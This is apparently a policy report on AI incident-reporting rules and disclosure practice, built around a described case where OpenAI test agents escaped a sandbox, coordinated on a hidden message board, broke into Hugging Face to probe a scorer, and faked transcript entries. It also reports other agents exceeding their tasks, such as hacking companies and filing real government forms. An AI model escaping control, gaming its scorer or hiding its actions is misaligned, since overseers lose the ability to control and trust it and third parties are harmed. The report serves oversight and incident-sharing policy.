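In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Soon afterwards, Arnold and Llerena checked whether this event met the state definition. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the result would be the same in the other two states.

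Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three headings don't apply. The fourth applies only if the breach satisfies all three of its parts.

The first is deception of the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may just have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

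The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, but only of a set target inside the sandbox. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because nothing they had seen suggested that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

The last part, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential for harm, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But one could reasonably argue that the breach meets this requirement. The law names three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and the agents displayed two of them: a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from their developer's control. An agent that can find an unknown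 flaw and use it against a technology company might also be able to damage a company whose failure would cost far more.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the law covers the breach, and that it certainly won't cover every event like it. They also notice that the requirement is circular, because officials would need the details of an incident to judge whether a model had been deceptive or had become more dangerous, but the developer must report those details only if it had. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois helps a little, because the developer can't wait until it is certain of the facts, but it doesn't help when everyone agrees on the facts and disagrees about what "catastrophic" means.

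A somewhat broader definition of a reportable incident would be unlikely to overwhelm California's emergency office, provided it didn't include every near miss. Few AI developers have to report, and a report can be a few sentences long. A narrow definition would still help keep the number of reports manageable. Banks file millions of suspicious activity reports, most of which seem to interest nobody, and the California office has far fewer analysts than FinCEN.

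### The same question in Europe

OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is still unclear whether the company had to report it.

Read strictly, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach. The breach caused no death or injury and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, and it isn't obvious that it infringed fundamental rights or seriously harmed property. However, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches supports that reading. The reading also makes sense because an AI regulator would want to know about a break-in at a company that hosts models for much of the industry.

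The dispute matters more for companies that haven't signed the Code. OpenAI signed it, so it had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches however the Act's definition is interpreted. Meta made no such promise, so if one of its agents broke into another company's systems, Meta could argue that the Act didn't require a report, and the Commission would have to defend its guidelines.

The European AI Office may now receive details about American companies that no American agency has a right to demand. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other governments that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision.

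### Federal rules in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out, according to Fischer and Presta. The coming 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure might make the shipping company report a break-in, but it wouldn't make the AI developer explain what its model had done.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft bill would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department of dangerous model capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. The draft doesn't yet have penalties, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. Unlike the state laws, the bill would cover a dangerous capability even if nobody had used it. It would also give many more people access to sensitive information,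 so it would need careful rules on what an alert to Congress may contain.

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary action. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and audits. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closer to a reporting standard because they invite reports of control incidents. That category clearly includes the Hugging Face breach and fits it better than any other official American definition, but reporting under it is voluntary. The breach may fall outside the definitions that make reporting mandatory.

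SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the federal guidance would be breaking California law. The October practices probably don't qualify currently, because reporting under them is voluntary. Illinois has a similar option, but the federal standard would also have to include independent audits.

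### The companies' own agreement

No regulator is a party to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, and the Forum doesn't want a warning between members to trigger a duty to report. But suppose one member notices that an agent built on another member's model has been hiding its actions from the company that made it, and warns the other member. In Illinois, the warning might give that member enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, which would start the 72-hour reporting period. A company that wanted to avoid this might prefer not to receive such warnings, or might ask for vaguer ones. The effect is probably small at present because so few events qualify as critical safety incidents, but it would grow if lawmakers lowered the threshold.

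But if sharing stays voluntary, each company chooses what others learn. A developer has good reason to share cases like the thirty accounts, because customers committed the misconduct and a warning makes the developer look vigilant. It has much less reason to tell competitors that its own agent escaped because staff had set up a test badly. The Forum's publications about the agreement don't show whether members share cases like that.

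Voluntary disclosure can also put more open companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a developer that describes an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's first summary of the Hugging Face breach, for example, prompted long lists of questions from outside experts and competitors' employees.

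## What have recent AI incident disclosures revealed and left out?

OpenAI answered some of those questions over the following five weeks, and outside investigators answered others. The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts of it and the investigators read many of the agents' raw records.

### Six weeks of announcements

The attack was heaviest between 11 and 13 July 2026. The table shows what followed. Most of its dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

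| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It didn't know whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face published a technical account, and OpenAI agreed terms with outside investigators |
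| 5 August | OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the investigators published 91 pages |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the announcement of 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens and said that the company had closed the flaws the intruder used. It also described in general terms how staff caught the intrusion, with language models sorting through security alerts and several signals together revealing the intruder. Hugging Face added that a serious alert would now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response had been slower during the weekend of the attack. This detail about detection was of little use to the next intruder because Hugging Face released it after fixing the problem.

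In its report, OpenAI also conceded that it had been unaware of the breach for a week and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But Forlini found the report noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's account of 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI left out code, the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, and the prompt that its researchers had given the agents.

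Security seems unlikely to explain the last two omissions. Anyone at the conference had already seen the messages. The prompt would help readers judge whether the researchers had pushed the agents to succeed at any cost, and it would reveal almost nothing about OpenAI's monitoring to someone trying to evade it. OpenAI may not have thought the prompt important, as Forlini suggests.

### What the investigators could see

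OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid anything. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and whether the breach was part of a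 wider pattern.

The investigators could interview staff and request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The conclusions they could draw changed a great deal from one visit to the next.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, later about 285, and 1.2 million entries from the message board | Too little time with the data for confident conclusions |
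| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | METR discovered that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | METR had over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

METR discovered the gap when it picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written the 15 about the attack. The transcripts included the agents behind only three of those messages. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then assembled a larger set of transcripts using a simple search that METR could follow. This time METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. METR concludes that those agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, though one miss in 100 is also compatible with a figure of about 95%.

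OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. That was a reasonable method, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest, but an investigator who accepted that selection would have missed most of the evidence. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so a report that ended with the second visit would have omitted one of its most important findings.

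The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up the other 5% of the attackers. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with this work until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. Other providers' filters had similarly blocked Hugging Face's analysis of attack logs. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a lot of data, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

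Before the report came out, METR had said that a full investigation of such an incident might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR spent only six days on its investigation and used unreliable assistants, but it thinks it could not have covered as much material in that time without them.

### What the investigators could publish

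METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, and OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. They tried to agree on wording that told readers what kind of information was missing. METR could also say at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't describe. It wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

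That statement is useful because readers can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed. If OpenAI had insisted on deleting a major finding, METR could have warned readers without revealing the finding. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

The redactions that METR describes include:

- How the unreleased model was trained and used.
- Most of the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.
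- How often the agents' working environments restarted, and how the agents studied these restarts.
- The names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

METR usually gives intellectual property as the reason OpenAI withheld information. That may be fair, because a competitor could learn something about OpenAI's training from the way its models reason, but it is a commercial reason unrelated to evasion. Restarts left gaps in the records, and some agents had hoped to use them to remove evidence, so more detail about them might help a later agent. OpenAI could have made a decent safety argument for withholding those details, but METR reports only the commercial reason.

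METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where METR's report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

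The criticism is fair about editorial control, but OpenAI gave outsiders more access than the law required. It gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and it twice invited them back when they complained of gaps. However, it didn't allow a check of its own account. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. Readers therefore have two documents about the same event, and nobody independent has compared OpenAI's version with the full records.

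### What they learned

OpenAI had already revealed at Black Hat that the agents shared a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

METR also changed the explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Early accounts said they did it to steal the answers to their test, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. METR found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, in case it could detect that they hadn't earned those answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

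The early accounts were partly right. METR's analysis agents reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but 89 as also interested in solutions or in other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

Many of the agents had been given unsolvable problems by mistake. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually went ahead anyway. METR describes one agent that refused to take part.

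The agents also tried to hide what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry, though it couldn't rule this out. These findings answer a question Arnold and Llerena left open about deception under the state laws, although most of the concealment seems to have been aimed at the scorer.

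METR presents these findings without giving evaders a usable method. The public could learn how many agents took part, what goals they pursued and whether they hid evidence of their actions, without learning how to do the same.

### An earlier incident outside the agreed dates

In early September, four outside researchers published a study of a German wiki for software developers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

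Most of this activity took place before the period OpenAI had set for METR, and whether it was part of a wider pattern was out of scope anyway. The four researchers could study it without an agreement with OpenAI because the agents had left traces on someone else's website. An outside monitor may therefore find some incidents more easily in the records of sites agents visit than in the records a developer offers.

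After the study came out, the European Commission's spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on the wiki incident. The spokesperson didn't say when the report had arrived, so we can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before the researchers made it public.

### Did OpenAI tell the European AI Office enough?

At the end of July, European Commission officials sounded fairly satisfied. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both companies had told them about their incidents before the public heard and had promised more information. Anthropic's incidents were the three cases it had found in the records of its cybersecurity tests.

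The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and on 29 August it sent AI developers its first formal requests for information. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and how developers monitor models already on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a developer can face a fine if its reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

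By October the AI Office had judged Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient as well as OpenAI's, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

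Most of what she asked for wouldn't help anyone evade detection. The number of incidents, their location and the models involved are simple facts, and the companies would give them to a regulator in confidence. How a developer monitors its models is more sensitive, but the AI Office can protect that part of a reply. If the companies left out the simple facts, they most likely hadn't collected them or didn't want to volunteer them.

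KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Fischer and Presta call the inquiry an investigation, but the Commission hadn't formally opened one when Bloomberg published *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* in December. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January, while a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

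The Commission may also have to defend its authority. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some experts think this exemption covers the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

### Why other disclosures took so long

A disclosure can be late because the company was slow to detect the incident, or because it knew and was slow to tell the people affected. The need to keep monitoring secret might justify some delay in telling the public, but it is a poor reason for not telling the victim.

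| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notifying those affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Nearly eight weeks | About a month |
| Anthropic model, false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Probably a week or so |

TechRadar puts the whole delay in the Australian case at 84 days, and Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the government. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. By its own account, then, it delayed to be thorough. Security was a reason to notify Australia sooner, because Australia needed to check the portal, and a private call to its officials would not have helped anyone evade detection. An unmonitored general inbox would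 also have been a bad place for sensitive details.

The Philadelphia case was mainly a failure of detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the July tip in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. Anthropic couldn't have reported the tip before noticing it, so the useful question is why its monitoring took so long.

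Anthropic disclosed another case the same month. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. Hoefer doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the applications, so we can't divide that delay in the same way. There was no obvious security reason to keep the applications secret, since no attacker was involved and the department said nobody had compromised its systems.

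In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Sources disagree about how long Google took to disclose this. TechRadar says that Google took roughly four months to confirm the break-ins, while Fischer and Presta say that it waited nearly two months to tell the public. Both could be right if Fischer and Presta count from the day Google found out, but they don't say so. They say that Google spoke only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. A delay could have been sensible while the three companies repaired their systems, but if that had been the reason, one would expect Google to disclose the break-ins once the repairs were done rather than when a journalist asked.

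Hoefer suggests that companies may hesitate for a different reason, which is that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same facts engineers need from a candid report, such as what failed and when the company knew. This probably explains more of the companies' silence than concern about evasion does, at least for incidents where the agents weren't trying to avoid monitors. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

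### What 59 disclosures left out

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, has tried to measure these habits. Its ledger covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results:

- The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.
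- 24% of the incidents had a fully disclosed root cause.
- 12% had the exact model and version.
- 92% of what Manifold calls core details, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were incomplete or missing.

Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that companies disclose too little, and it had to judge for itself what counts as full disclosure. The ledger also contains only incidents that became public. An incident kept secret for a year wouldn't appear, so the true median delay could be longer. Other people would also get a different total. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts from four developers between July and October 2026, but his own tally of incidents is more than 80.

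The median combines delays in detection with delays in notification. By this measure, the Philadelphia case looks about as bad as the Australian one, although Anthropic seems to have told the police much sooner after discovering it.

The low figure for models and versions is the hardest to defend. Other customers need the version to tell whether they are using the same system, and disclosing it reveals nothing about the monitors. A company may have a better reason to withhold the root cause while the fault is unfixed. But if that explained most of the missing causes, companies should have added many of them after making repairs. Rechecking the oldest entries in the ledger could test this.

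### When withholding is easier to defend

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, so other defenders couldn't search their own logs for the group or check Anthropic's claims.

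Anthropic had a plausible security reason for withholding the group's addresses, because the group could read the report too. But the addresses were probably already losing their value when Anthropic published, because the group knew Anthropic had closed its accounts. Defenders could still have used them to look for past break-ins. Anthropic could give defenders the addresses privately, but that wouldn't help the public check the report.

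One way to address that problem is to have outsiders review the redactions. METR has also reviewed an unredacted Anthropic risk report. This arrangement is simpler than the one at OpenAI because the reviewer reads a finished document and can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. But reading the full report doesn't show whether it matches the company's records. To check that, a reviewer needs transcripts and a way to test whether they are complete, as METR had in August.

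A reviewer already inside the company could start sooner. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In the meantime, agents had gained further access to OpenAI's systems, and METR couldn't completely rule out that the agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. A reviewer there in mid-July might have secured a copy earlier.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much the evaluators add will depend on whether they can choose which records to read and can publish their disagreements with the company. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described a system in which the companies decide what to report, when and how.

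## How could AI incident data be shared in stages?

Since at least 2024, researchers have proposed ways to take some of these decisions away from the companies. The proposals differ on which events developers should report, who may see the details, and how to get developers to cooperate.

### Four proposals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to give different audiences different data. Governments would get the most, including how a company trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, harms and safeguards. A report to them would describe a dangerous use of a model but not the model's architecture or training data. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. The proposal doesn't include the general public as an audience.

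This division protects trade secrets better than it protects detection details. Kolt and colleagues include "monitoring procedures" among the safeguards that developers would describe to competitors and outside experts. The group behind the thirty accounts would gain far more from those procedures than from a model's architecture. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals might intercept reports, and they want recipients to have strong security. But it would be safer to put detection details in a separate category with fewer readers.

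In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a law with a narrower purpose. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an extreme threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then demand the records and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

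Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. The developer's case had claimed that the model's safeguards would hold, so this counts as an incident. The developer calls the agency's emergency line six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days later, the agency starts to investigate. It reads the attacker's full exchanges with the model and works out how the attacker got past the filter. The agency then writes test prompts that exploit the same weakness and makes developers run them before releasing new models.

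Other developers can therefore find out whether their systems have the weakness without reading the case report. But the test prompts are also a list of ways to get past a filter, so the agency would have to protect them carefully.

Staff can quickly decide whether an event is an incident by comparing it with a written list of claims. But Ortega acknowledges that a developer that claims less has fewer incidents to report. The agency could address this by reviewing each case before release. The proposal also covers only models in public use, while most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased model.

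Sidhu and colleagues propose that developers send an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one reference number, and mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. Developers could then report early without overstating their certainty. But the five principles for these reports don't cover who may read them, and the template includes both the date the incident began and the date someone detected it. Together these dates reveal how long detection took, so whoever receives the form should remove one of them before passing it on.

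GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, responds to the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would be independently investigated. Developers would have to keep specified records, make it easier to identify whose agent took an action, and plan repairs, which would later be checked. Lessons would be shared with other developers. Governments would also try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report.

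| Proposal | What developers would report | Who would see the details | Why developers would cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Capabilities, safeguards, incidents and near misses | Governments; in part, contributing developers and experts | Access to others' reports, safe harbours, penalties for false reports |
| Ortega | Events that weaken a claim about national security | One government agency | A legal duty |
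| Sidhu and colleagues | Incidents, with the mandatory scope left open | The body that receives the reports | A first form that accepts estimates |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Independent investigators, in serious cases | A legal duty, with safe harbours on trial |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also proposed an independent investigation agency and a way for the public to report incidents. Such reports could matter a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

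### When a company says that sharing is unsafe

Any of these systems will sometimes face a developer that refuses to hand something over for security reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act has a procedure for a similar dispute. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, and Article 40 lets approved researchers study their data to understand risks to society:

1. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a request.
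2. The platform has 15 days to object. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets.
3. If it objects, it must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
4. The regulator decides within 15 days.

The third step is the most useful one to copy because it would make it harder for a company to keep refusing requests only to avoid embarrassment. Suppose researchers asked an AI developer how its staff found every group of linked accounts in the past year. The developer could reasonably object, but it would have to offer something else, such as counts by type of signal and a supervised visit to read fifty cases.

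The Act doesn't give researchers a general right to see AI incident records. The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in late October 2025, so little is known yet about how regulators settle disputes over security.

### Checking data without taking it away

An outside monitor can test a developer's claims without keeping a copy of the records. The most direct way is supervised access, in which the monitor reads the records at the developer's offices or on its systems, as METR did after the Hugging Face breach.

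A larger pilot began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on each assessment's needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months. One claim it will test is that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, so it will look for control incidents.

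Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms for handling withheld evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that. Readers would then know there was a gap, and an evader would learn little from it.

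Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they don't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The published terms contain nothing like the European rule that a company must offer an alternative.

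Another method is a secure computing environment, where outsiders can analyse raw records but can't copy them. Staff check each table or note before it leaves. The UK's Office for National Statistics has long let accredited researchers use confidential data in this way. An environment for AI incidents would need enough computing power for investigators to run their own analysis tools, since there may be too many transcripts for people to read, as there were for METR. It would be better for a third party to run the environment, because a developer running it could see which records the investigators opened and guess what they suspected.

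Investigators who don't need to read individual records can send questions and get back only summaries. OpenSAFELY, which supports research on English health records, has worked this way since 2020. Researchers write their programs using made-up patient data, the programs run on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The public can see every program. The FDA's Sentinel system also sends questions to the data, and Anthropic is testing summary access to its usage data. The monitor still has to prevent people from combining narrow questions to isolate one case, for example by adding noise to the answers. Summaries also can't show whether staff classified the cases correctly.

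### What 300 cases can show

To find that out, the monitor can read a random sample. Suppose a developer's staff closed 100,000 alerts in a year, and an auditor reads 300 of them, drawn at random, without finding a wrong decision. If the true share of wrong decisions is p, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence:

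(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

An error rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 cases and find no errors. The table shows how easily a sample of 300 can miss rare mistakes.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions in 100,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
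| 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% |

A simple random sample will almost certainly miss the ten most serious mistakes, so an auditor who mainly wants to find those should separately sample a larger share of the cases with the greatest potential harm. If there are 500 of these cases and the auditor reads 150 without finding an error, it can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 500 are wrong.

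The auditor also has to prevent the developer from altering the list. Before the auditor draws the random numbers, the developer could number every closed case and give the auditor a hash of the list, which would expose any later change. The hash wouldn't prove that the list was complete to begin with, so the auditor should also pick some events from another source, such as payment logs or complaints, and check that they appear on the list. METR made a similar check and discovered that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

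These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every wrong decision it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, the 1% limit becomes about 1.25%. The calculations also cover only alerts that staff reviewed, not incidents that the monitors never flagged.

### A staged design

The design below combines these proposals with practices from other fields. No government or company has adopted the whole design. The numbers of days are judgements, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

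| Audience | Data | Delay after the developer confirms the incident | Who decides | How someone reviews a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those harmed | What the intruder or agent reached, and what to repair | One day | The developer | The regulator can notify them itself |
| Regulator | A short notice, then a full case report with detection details; raw records on request | One day for the notice, ten for the report | The law | A court decides; until then the regulator can read the disputed part at the developer's office |
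| Other developers | Indicators and described patterns | Two days | The developer | The regulator decides within five days whether to order sharing |
| Independent auditor | Raw records under supervision, including a sample | From day 14 | The auditor chooses the records | The developer must offer an alternative; the regulator decides within 15 days |
| Approved researchers | Answers to summary-only questions | From day 90 | An independent panel | The same procedure as for the auditor |
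| Public | A short notice, then a report that lists what is missing and why | 30 days for the notice, 90 for the report | The developer, after the auditor has read the full version | The regulator reviews every omission on day 90 and every six months after that |

The case report has a separate section for detection details, which only the regulator and the auditor receive automatically. The developer may also share these details with a particular competitor that needs them. It can withhold information from a wider audience if releasing it would help people evade detection, expose a fault before it is repaired, interfere with a police investigation, or reveal personal data or a genuine trade secret, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

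The developer lists each omission with the reason for it and the date of its next review. If nobody can justify the omission again on that date, the developer must publish the information. A detection signal that still works can stay secret for years, but someone outside the company has to agree at each review.

### From day 0 to day 90

The thirty accounts show how the stages would work. On day 0, staff notice that several accounts paid with the same card, trace the others, and confirm that the group is breaking into the shipping company's systems.

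| Day | What happens | What stays back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff copy the records, close the accounts and tell the shipping company which of its systems the group reached | How staff linked the accounts |
| 1 | The regulator gets a notice that marks the start date as estimated and the damage as unknown | The full report, which isn't ready |
| 2 | Four other developers get the group's network addresses and a description of how it divided the work | The shared card |
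| 10 | The regulator gets the full case report, including the card and the three-week delay | Uninvolved customers' personal data |
| 14 | The auditor starts reading the raw records | Nothing the auditor needs |
| 30 | The public learns that a group used many accounts to attack a transport company, and that staff closed the accounts | The company's name, the card, the delay and the addresses |
| 90 | The developer publishes its report, and the regulator reviews each omission | The card, the exact dates and the company's name |

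On day 3, one of the four developers finds twelve accounts that used the same addresses. It calls the first developer, and the two compare payment records and find the same card, so the second developer can close its twelve accounts too. The other three developers never learn about the card.

The auditor finds that the case report left out an earlier alert. It had gone off on one of the accounts sixteen days before staff closed them, and a reviewer had dismissed it. The auditor then checks a random sample of 300 other closed alerts and disagrees with two of the decisions. That suggests an error rate of about 0.7%, though it could be as high as about 2%. The developer gives its reviewers new instructions and adds a second reader for alerts about possible break-ins.

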